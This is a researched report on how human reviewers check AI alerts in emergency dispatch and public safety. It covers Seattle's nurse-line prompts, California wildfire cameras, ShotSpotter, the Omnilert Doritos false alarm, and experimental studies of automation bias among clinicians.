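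### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

Michael Sayre, who co-authored the trial, is the medical director of the Seattle Fire Department. Seattle signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the company's AI only to check finished calls. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the live prompts, which began in December 2023, were meant specifically to make dispatchers more consistent in sending callers to the nurse line, since some did so more readily than others.

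In a 2024 Corti news release, Sayre credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line. When Beekman asked about this in 2026, a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. A Corti spokesperson added that the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

The differences between dispatchers did not shrink, as Sayre acknowledged at a symposium in 2025. This is compatible with the overall rise in transfers. If one dispatcher transfers 4% of her callers and another 8%, and both transfer a third more after the prompts arrive, the second still transfers twice the share that the first does. The remaining differences may even be a sign that dispatchers are using their own judgement, since accepting every prompt should have made them more alike. But they also mean that a caller's chance of getting an ambulance quickly still depends partly on who answers the phone.

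Unlike Copenhagen, Seattle had no comparison group, so its prompts may not have changed what dispatchers did. Part of the 32% change could have come from something else, such as a growing number of minor calls. But the prompts could plausibly have had more effect than Copenhagen's alerts, which changed little. Minor complaints are far more common than cardiac arrests, so a prompt about the nurse line is more likely to be right, and it may remind a busy dispatcher of an option they hadn't considered. Accepting it also avoids sending an ambulance, whereas acting on a Copenhagen alert meant sending one.

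Nobody outside the department can say whether the extra transfers were good for the callers. Those callers might have had sore throats and would otherwise have tied up an ambulance, or they might have needed one. The city didn't track what happened to them, and Beekman reports that the department had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes.

The Copenhagen design would suit Seattle well. The software could hide half its prompts at random, and the city could then compare what happened to callers in the two groups. The Copenhagen researchers left out callers who turned out not to have the condition the software suspected. Seattle would need to include them, because a mistaken transfer is the error that matters most here.

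Sayre was more confident at the symposium, where he said that the department had validated that the system can work and that "the next step is to turn it on for higher-acuity calls", meaning more serious ones. A rise in transfers is weak support for that step. It shows that dispatchers can work with the prompts, but the department had published no evidence of how often the prompts were wrong, and a wrong prompt could do far more damage on a serious call.

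The department's main defence is that its dispatchers make every decision. Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the department had been conservative in using AI on live calls, limiting it to the nurse line, and that patients' confidential information was not at risk. Fire chief Harold Scoggins also pointed to the department's limited number of units and a "rapidly rising call load", according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). If the prompts correctly identify callers whom a nurse can help, they free ambulances for other patients.

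### A death that came before the prompts

The nurse line came to public attention through a case that did not involve live AI prompts. In 2022, a dispatcher transferred Pamela Hogan, 71, to the nurse line. According to a lawsuit her estate brought against the city and its ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling 911 again several times, and died without receiving care. AMR, which also runs the nurse line, settled the suit in the summer of 2026.

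The live prompts started more than a year after Hogan's call. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, still links the AI to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. This mistake is easy to make because news reports discuss the nurse line and the AI together.

Hogan's death is still relevant to the prompts because it shows how badly a transfer can go. A 2022 change to AMR's contract created the exemption from time standards that let her wait, and that exemption was still in force in June 2026. A dispatcher who accepts a mistaken prompt therefore puts the caller under the same exemption.

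### The council's questions and the 2019 warning

In September 2026, Bob Kettle, who chairs the city council's public safety committee, questioned fire officials about the nurse line and the AI, and asked whether the parts of the system worked together as intended. He had earlier said, EMS1 reported, that he supported the nurse line because some triage is necessary and that he generally trusted the dispatchers.

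According to Beekman, Kettle pressed Scoggins on the untracked waits. Scoggins replied that AMR was responsible for tracking these calls, because dispatchers had identified them as less serious and they were "now out of our system". Kettle answered that residents just want to know whether help is coming and when. Another council member, Rob Saka, welcomed the assurance that humans remained in the loop.

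A dispatcher can refuse a prompt that sounds wrong when she is deciding whether to transfer a caller, but if she accepts it and the caller gets worse an hour later, she may not find out or learn from it. Researchers in Copenhagen could check which alerts had been right by linking each call to a national registry, but a Seattle dispatcher who transfers the wrong person finds out only if the caller rings back and somebody connects the two calls.

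Kettle mainly asked the city to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider holding them to time standards, as some other cities do. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before it expires, so this may take a while. Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program's effectiveness, but gave no details.

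A technology officer in the city government wrote the 2019 memo about possible bias, which The Seattle Times reported on in November 2026. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but these made almost no progress, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The city also never assessed the AI under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that observe people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice.

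Her warning fits Scoggins's statement to the council that the prompts depend on a caller's words, pace and tone. Someone who speaks slowly and flatly because of an old stroke might register as calmer than they are. Comparing many calls could show whether such callers get more prompts, but the city would also need to track what happens after a transfer to learn whether the prompts harm them.

Experts have called for the department to suspend the AI until it completes a public evaluation, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). The case for suspension is fairly strong as long as nobody knows how often the prompts are wrong. But a suspension would not fix the untracked waits on the nurse line, because dispatchers transferred callers there before the prompts existed and would continue to do so.

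### Other ways to use AI in a call centre

An alert can also go to someone who isn't handling the call. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software detects keywords in 911 calls and alerts a supervisor, who can then listen live, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025). The supervisor doesn't have to question the caller, so they can give the alert their full attention. But this depends on a supervisor being free, and the software will miss emergencies that callers describe in words that aren't on its list.

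New Orleans goes further and lets AI answer some 911 calls. After a newspaper suggested in July 2026 that AI would replace the human call-takers, the district that runs the service objected that the tool had been in use for two years and was used very narrowly. Northeastern Global News's *911 gets an AI assist* (2026) reports that the AI takes a call only when the dispatchers are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of an already reported vehicle crash. Anyone calling about something else goes to a person.

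The aim is to keep thirty drivers reporting the same pile-up from delaying a caller with chest pain. This is the reverse of the Copenhagen problem, because nearly all the calls that reach the AI are probably duplicates. Software that labeled every call a duplicate would therefore be highly accurate but would miss every separate crash.

Stephen Wood, a professor at Northeastern University, encountered this problem as a flight paramedic. While his team was treating a badly injured person, a call came in from nearby about a similar injury. The dispatchers assumed it was the same incident. Then somebody wondered why anyone would call 20 minutes later, when helicopters were already circling overhead, and it turned out to be a second crash. Wood thinks AI wouldn't notice a clue like that. But experienced people also missed it at first, and his story doesn't establish what current AI can do. Testing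 AI on recorded calls about separate crashes in the same area would be more informative.

Dispatchers do not approve these AI conversations live. Callers are protected by the 200-metre rule and by the AI's ability to detect a different emergency and pass the call on. If the AI misses one, the call does not reach a dispatcher who would have understood it.

Experts can also shape a system before and during its use, as they did in Nashville, where new call-takers practise with software that plays the part of emergency callers (Chen and Ma, 2026). In six months, 190 people used it for 1,120 sessions. The software doesn't handle live calls, so its mistakes put no caller at immediate risk, although they could teach a trainee something wrong.

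The researchers first assumed that the software should cover as many kinds of incident as possible. Trials of an early version with call-taking staff showed that variety among callers mattered more. A calm English speaker and a panicking caller with little English need different skills from the call-taker, even if both are reporting a heart attack. The staff began bringing clips of real calls and asking whether the software could reproduce a particular kind of distress. They met the researchers 27 times over the six months.

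The staff also helped turn 1,651 requirements from their protocols into precise rules for assessing trainees. One rule is to ask for the address within the call-taker's first three turns. The language model answers only small questions, such as whether the trainee asked for the address, and a conventional program applies the rules. When a trainee disputes a result, quality assurance staff check the recording before the developers change anything. The staff found that the trainee, not the software, had made the mistake in 28.24% of the reported errors. One trainee thought the software hadn't given them credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that they had asked for it and moved on without confirming it.

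This arrangement lets Nashville's staff resolve disagreements between trainees and the software without assuming that either is right. Copenhagen and Seattle also have to decide what to do when users and software disagree. The figures don't show whether Nashville's trainees go on to handle real calls better, and checking a disputed training session without time pressure is much easier than judging an alert during an emergency. But a dispatch service could use the same method on ignored alerts, by having experienced call-takers review a sample each week and tell the developers which were useless.

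In the December 2026 survey that Carey reported, emergency communications professionals wanted AI to start with routine work and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. These are opinions from people whose own jobs are in question. The 911 agencies in Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, have begun roughly as the respondents wanted, with AI agents on their non-emergency lines, though Snohomish also uses an AI assistant on emergency calls. In New Orleans, some 911 callers already speak to AI without a dispatcher on the line.

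## Do human checks stop false alarms from cameras and sensors reaching responders?

Unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, who could keep questioning the caller when they doubted an alert, staff who check alerts from cameras and microphones usually have nobody to question. They have to decide whether to send a fire engine or armed police based on a photograph, a short video or a recording of a bang.

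Systems that detect smoke, gunfire and guns work in much the same way. A sensor picks something up, software classifies it, and a trained person confirms or rejects the classification within seconds or minutes. Responders should be alerted only if that person confirms it. Services need this very quick form of sign-off before action because real events are so rare that most alerts are false, even from good software.

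### Smoke on mountain cameras

The University of California San Diego runs a camera network called ALERTCalifornia with the state's fire agency, CAL FIRE, and other partners. The network had more than 1,200 cameras by June 2026, according to Security Today's *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection* (2026). The cameras take a picture every two minutes, KESQ reports, and software looks for changes that might be a column of smoke and alerts staff at a dispatch or intelligence centre when it finds one. Someone at the centre must verify the alert before any engines are sent.

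GovTech reports that a camera alert about a fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento, reached a CAL FIRE command centre at 2:33 a.m. on 6 July, before anybody had called 911. Staff verified the alert and sent crews, who put the fire out before it spread beyond a patch 30 feet square. *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) recounts how a text message about a "confirmed" anomaly woke battalion chief Scott Slumpff just before 3 a.m. in August 2023. He would probably start sleeping through such messages if he received one for every dust cloud.

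Staff at these centres can gather more evidence before they decide. Officials at partner agencies can pan and zoom the cameras, according to EMS1, and can wait two minutes for the next picture. Many also know the area. TNN Support's *California deploys AI-powered wildfire detection systems* lists fog, haze, tractor dust and geothermal steam among the causes of false positives, and someone who has watched the same valley for years may know where the steam rises. At that stage, engineers at DigitalPath, which developed the software, were checking each detection by hand. They presumably understood the software's weaknesses better than the fire staff did but knew the area less well.

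Rejected alerts also help improve the software. Brian Norton of ALERTCalifornia, who spent 35 years in the fire service, told CBS News that when a person marks a detection as dust, the software becomes less likely to mistake something similar for smoke.

According to CAL FIRE, cameras picked up 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in its area in one year, including 636 that nobody had yet reported to 911. GovTech gives this last figure as 38%, which is its share of the fires that the cameras picked up. As a share of all the fires, it is about 8%. CBS News reported an earlier CAL FIRE figure as 40% of fires since 10 July, but if the agency was counting in the same way, that was also a share of the fires on camera.

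The figures come from CAL FIRE rather than the software's maker, but CAL FIRE is hardly neutral, since it had put more than $20 million into the network over four years, according to ALERTCalifornia. A bigger problem is that the figures cover fires, not alerts. They don't show how many alerts the staff rejected, how long each check took or how often crews drove out to what turned out to be dust. They are good evidence that cameras sometimes find a fire first, but almost no evidence of how well the human check works. All 21 CAL FIRE dispatch centres have had the tool since September 2023, according to Wildfire Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*, so the staff must have rejected a great many alerts by now. A count of those rejections would be more useful than another early-detection percentage.

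### A bang that may be gunfire

ShotSpotter, a system from the California company SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire. Software estimates where a loud bang came from and what made it. A company reviewer then listens to the recording and can confirm the software's label or change it, for example from gunfire to fireworks. Police receive an alert if the reviewer decides the sound was probably a gunshot. The reviewer can't wait for more evidence, as a dispatcher watching a smoke plume can, because the sound is already over.

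Chicago's inspector general examined what police found when they responded to these alerts, all of which had already passed the company's review. The city recorded 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, and 9.1% led to evidence of a gun-related offence, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. About 2% (1,056) appeared to have led directly to police stopping someone.

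The 91% figure may include correct alerts, so it is not a false-alarm rate. If someone fires two shots from a car at night, hits nobody and drives away with the spent casings still in the car, officers who arrive a few minutes later will find an empty street and have nothing to put in their report, even though the alert was correct. Officers may also find evidence but fail to record it in a way that anyone can trace back to the alert. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* says only that responses rarely produced "documented evidence" of a gun-related crime, and the office complained that police record-keeping hindered a proper analysis, as the Associated Press reported.

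The company replied that the report did not suggest the alerts were anything other than gunfire. It told Fox News that an independent audit had put its accuracy at 97%, based on feedback from more than 120 customers. That figure may be too high, because police can report only the errors they know about, and officers who find an empty street can't tell whether the bang was a gun or a firework. A firework could easily count towards the 97%. The inspector general's 9.1% has the opposite problem, since it would leave out the shots from the car. The true positive predictive value is probably between the two figures, but that range is too wide to be much use to a city deciding whether to pay for the system.

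To narrow the uncertainty, the city could fire blanks and set off fireworks at recorded times and places, without telling the reviewers, and then check which sounds became alerts.

New York's results were similar. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) put the share of alerts that identified confirmed shootings at 13%. The share was 20% in the best month audited, according to Smart Cities Dive, which also reports the company's objection that the audit focused on the wrong metrics. As in Chicago, these percentages are minimums, because some real shootings may go unconfirmed. But officers had to respond to every alert, including 940 in June 2023.

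The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that the company's contract set performance targets for missed incidents, which the company met most of the time. No target measured whether alerts turned out to be confirmed shootings, and the contract had no penalty for false positives.

Under these standards, the company has a missed incident on its record if a reviewer rejects an ambiguous bang and somebody turns out to have been shot, but it loses nothing if she confirms a firework as a shot. A reviewer who follows the company's interest will therefore confirm nearly everything that might be a shot, however good her hearing is. The comptroller's office concluded that the standards led to over-reporting of loud noises, though it audited the police department's oversight of the contract, not the decisions of individual reviewers.

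Leaning towards confirmation can be reasonable. If a man is bleeding on a pavement and nobody has called 911, the alert may be his only chance, which would justify a few wasted police trips. But the company decides how far to lean, while police and residents bear the consequences of false alerts. New York's officers spent hundreds of hours a month on unconfirmed alerts. In Chicago, the inspector general found evidence that frequent alerts had changed how some officers saw and treated people in those neighbourhoods. A city could partly correct this by setting a target for false alerts as well as for missed shootings, and by having its own staff listen to a sample of the recordings.

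New York's police department later tried to extend the contract, but the city comptroller refused to register the extension, partly because of flaws in how the department had handled it. The comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* repeats the criticism that the contract gave the company a significant incentive to over-report.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

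On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos while he and three other teenagers waited for lifts home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school's cameras fed Omnilert Gun Detect, a program that looks for objects resembling firearms. It flagged what he was holding as a gun, with 90% probability, according to a lawsuit that Matthews (2026) describes in *What is Omnilalert?*. State investigators found that the software had reacted to a combination of his hand movements, the object's position and the way it reflected light.

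Omnilert's monitoring staff checked the alert first and forwarded it to the school system and the police. A second group of reviewers assessed it correctly almost immediately. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
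| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Officers approached the boys with guns drawn, handcuffed all four and searched them, according to the lawsuit. They found no weapon. The reviewers had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

The principal was the first to miss the cancellation. Under the district's procedure, the central safety office decides whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts only for awareness. But she received the same alarming picture as the people who had to decide. She opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The state's inspector general for education found that zooming in this way on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message, according to The Banner.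 The principal told investigators that she tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

*Students Sue Omnilert Over False AI Gun Alert* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the principal then sent a screenshot of the alert to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the county police. Unlike the system that recorded the alert's status, a screenshot doesn't update when somebody cancels the alert. By the time the first patrol officer arrived, the police were treating the case as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

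The police department already had the information that would have stopped the response. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the department, and ten of the fifteen people who received the notification belonged to it. But the officers on their way to the school had not seen the cancellation, according to the complaint summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). After the search, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," so at least one of them knew where the alarm had come from.

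Several officers then looked at the picture and decided that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, WMAR-2 News reported. They had just searched the boy and found no gun, which made their judgement easier than the one Omnilert's staff had faced. But the school safety officials had reached the same conclusion without knowing that.

Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. This defence is reasonable for the software, which nobody expects to be right every time, but weaker for the company's reviewers, who forwarded the picture, and for a message format in which a user could miss the cancellation.

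### Would the proposed repairs work?

The district promised to include reminders about alerts in its annual safety training and told administrators to take any concerns to its safety or schools directors. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format. The office also noted that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

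The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that responding officers know when a call began with an AI alert. The committee represents the students, so it has an interest in finding fault, but these police-side changes address the failure well. Training depends on a frightened principal remembering the procedure months later, and the principal's mistake would do much less harm if the dispatcher could see "cancelled, 7:06 p.m." on the screen.

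The committee also proposes requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This would have prevented the armed response at Kenwood, but the rule should have an exception for new evidence. Reviewers can cancel a true alert, and a principal who then sees a gun through her office window should be able to call the police immediately. A second look at the same picture wouldn't justify an immediate call.

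The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the system, reasoning that it looks at objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disagrees with that finding. Software that ignores race can still misread objects more often against some clothing or skin tones, and only a comparison of many alerts would show whether this system does. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software can't answer that question, because it concerns the principal's decision.

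The human checks removed nearly all the false alarms. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged in Baltimore County, according to Matthews, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that went on to the schools required a call to the police. So of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required calling the police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, which somewhat overstates the case because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The district allocates $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, or about $5 a student.

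Those checks are worth having, but the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, enough that even a rare failure matters. Each alert went to principals as well as to the people who could cancel it, so someone could act on an image after the reviewers had dismissed it.

### A gun that raised no alert

In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, then killed himself. The school's cameras fed Omnilert's software, but it raised no alert. *Un superviviente de un tiroteo escolar demanda a la empresa* (Luis A., 2026) reports that a district spokesman said the attacker wasn't close enough to a camera for an accurate reading. A student injured by the gunman sued the company in May 2026, arguing that it had not properly disclosed how much the system depends on distance, lighting and camera placement. No court has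 ruled on those claims yet.

Better reviewers could not have helped at Antioch, because the software sent them nothing to check.

The same limit applies to smoke detection. Before CAL FIRE had the AI, its staff watched the camera feeds themselves. Now they need to check the screen only after the AI flags a possible fire, Phillip SeLegue, the agency's intelligence chief, told GovTech. This spares them a tiring job that they couldn't do well across more than a thousand cameras, but it also makes them less likely to notice a plume that the software misses.

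Reviewers can reduce missed events indirectly. Because they discard most false alarms, the operator can make the software more sensitive, so that it flags fainter smoke or less distinct objects. The reviewers then have more alerts to check and may let more mistakes through. Greater sensitivity wouldn't help if the camera's image had too little detail for either the software or a person to recognise a gun, which seems to have been the problem at Antioch.

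Otherwise, responders have to learn of a missed event from another source. The cameras didn't detect 5,885 of the 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's figures. Many of those were probably out of view, and the agency learned of them anyway, often presumably because somebody saw smoke and called 911. Gunfire that the microphones miss may also lead to a call, especially if someone is hurt. In a school, the first person to notice a gun that the cameras missed may be a student who is already in danger. Baltimore County's schools therefore also have security vestibules, safety assistants and a second weapons detection system called Open Gate, any of which might stop a gun that Omnilert's software can't detect.

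## How often do experts miss AI errors, and what helps them catch more?

Experts who see a wrong answer from an AI system often accept it, sometimes in cases they would have judged correctly alone. How often this happens varies widely between experiments. In one with pathology experts, the rate was about 7%, while in another, inexperienced mammogram readers got about 80% of cases wrong when the AI's answer was wrong. These figures measure different things, and neither can be used to predict how a call centre's own staff would perform. The experiments are more useful for identifying what makes reviewers easier to mislead and, less clearly, what helps them. Nearly all come from medicine, where researchers can usually find out afterwards what was wrong with the patient.

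### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, ran one of the largest experiments. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Their paper, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, appeared in June 2025 (Ohio State University, *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2025).

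Each participant played a nurse who monitors patients remotely, and worked through ten past intensive-care cases. They saw each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Sometimes they also saw an AI-generated percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. They then rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others.

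Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Morey, Rayo and Woods give these figures in their own account of the study, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Performance can fall by more than 100% because the percentages don't count wrong answers. They compare the change in concern with the gap between participants' ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients when they had no AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that they gave a typical emergency patient a 7 and a typical non-emergency patient a 4, a gap of 3 points. A good prediction that raises the emergency patient's rating to 8.8 improves performance by 60%. A bad one that lowers it to 4 makes performance 100% worse, because the nurse is no more worried about her than about a typical non-emergency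 patient. At 120% worse, her rating is 3.4, and the nurse would probably go to the non-emergency patient first.

These results are for the AI's best and worst predictions, so they don't show how often a hospital's nurses would be misled, which depends on how often the hospital's algorithm is badly wrong. The results are worrying because the algorithm did poorly on cases that participants handled easily without it. Participants knew enough to catch the errors, but when shown a misleading percentage, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

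Even annotations that pointed to data contradicting the prediction didn't keep participants from being misled by it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which, Rayo said, "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect on participants' ratings. The researchers' later analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and the researchers don't blame laziness.

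Students have less experience than working nurses, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much that matters. Other experiments can provide more evidence on the effect of experience.

### Does experience protect reviewers?

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of oxygen or build-up of carbon dioxide. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient may have several at once. Each cause has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions.

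Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. On decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, they were right 62% of the time unaided and 50% when they saw its prediction. With the AI, they gave unnecessary treatments more often (55% of the time, up from 40%) and withheld necessary ones more often (41%, up from 31%). The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness may explain a little of the decline.

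Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time than physicians, lost more accuracy. Two studies of medical images found a similar pattern. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with deliberately wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans, with and without AI, for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Some of the AI's findings were harmless variations in anatomy.

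| Experiment | What the figures measure | Least experienced or trained | Most experienced or trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Fall in treatment accuracy from no AI to wrong AI | 18 points | 10 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings with right advice, then with wrong advice | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 82.3%, then 45.5% |
| Aneurysm study | Scans rated unremarkable without AI, then with a false AI finding | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

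The very experienced aneurysm readers seem immune to wrong advice, but each percentage in that row comes from only 30 readings. The mammogram figures compare readings made with right advic​e to readings made with wrong advice, though *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) does not spell this out. The fall therefore includes both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice, and only a comparison with unaided reading can separate the two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, treats results that lack the necessary comparison as signals for further research rather than demonstrated effects.

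Some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have an incentive to accept the AI's answer quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Three other studies that used experts in this way found bias, but much less of it.

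Still, the clinicians and radiologists in the table were doing something close to their usual work, so lack of interest in the task can't be the whole explanation. Experience seems to help, but very experienced mammogram readers still got more than half the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. Morey and his co-authors go further, saying in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. A service would be unwise to exempt senior reviewers from testing.

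### Why a reviewer accepts a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Researchers call these errors of commission and omission, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. A dispatcher makes an error of commission if she sends a seriously ill caller to a nurse line because of a prompt. She makes an error of omission if she stops listening for signs of cardiac arrest because no alert has appeared, and so misses an arrest. Most of the experiments here measure commission, which is easier to test because researchers need only display a wrong answer.

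One mechanism is anchoring, in which a piece of information pulls a person's judgement towards it. Researchers can measure the pull when people give a number before and after seeing advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and she settles on 45%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its answer.

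In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In a statistical model of the results, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, and the experts' overall performance improved with AI, but people also average when the AI is badly wrong.

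In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts changed a correct first estimate to a wrong one after bad AI advice at a rate of about 7%. The study cites rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may give a different answer even without AI. The study had no comparison group that made both estimates unaided, which would have shown how much.

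The experts had a time limit on half the images. The limit didn't make them abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI under the limit. Earlier research is mixed, and some studies found that people rely less on automation when hurried. It is reasonable to worry about a dispatcher with only seconds to judge an alert, but the pathology results don't establish how she would behave.

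In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Requiring paperwork only for overrides adds this kind of effort. Reviewers also defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

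Reviewers can also lose vigilance when errors are rare. If an AI is right 999 times in 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right, and her daily work gives her little reason to change. People generally miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. This makes the experiments hard to apply to live services. In Dratsch's experiment, 12 of the 40 mammograms came with wrong advice, and a live service would soon drop an AI that unreliable. Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors in practice than in the laboratory. But a clinician with a real patient may also take more care than Jabbour's participants, who filled in an online survey for a $50 gift card.

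The mix of cases can also affect a reviewer's standards. If software sorts mammograms so that one radiologist sees unusually many cancers, she may unconsciously change how much evidence she needs to call something suspicious. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this possibility, which matters for any service that sends its experts only the risky cases.

Too many false alerts have the opposite effect from too few errors, because staff with alert fatigue stop giving each alert proper attention and miss the true ones. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes over-reliance on automation from disuse, which false alarms often cause. Fatigue may partly explain why Copenhagen's alerts changed so little, though dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, given the odds that any one of them was correct.

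Experts can also undervalue good advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also neglected the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If a radiologist and an AI both mistake the same shadow for a tumour, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A measure that only makes reviewers more suspicious of AI could therefore make some of them perform worse.

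### Are experts and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread.

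People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). So most of these combinations fell short of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, and on average, using only the better of the two would have given better results.

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment by Cabrera and others. On bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. The researchers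 suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so expert intervention may now lower average performance on many more tasks. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

This is a serious objection to having experts review everything, but for safety-critical work it is less serious than it first appears. The analysis pooled average scores, and an expert could lower the average slightly while preventing the few errors that would kill someone. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their combined result was positive but too uncertain to support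 a conclusion.

### Does long use of AI wear down an expert's skill?

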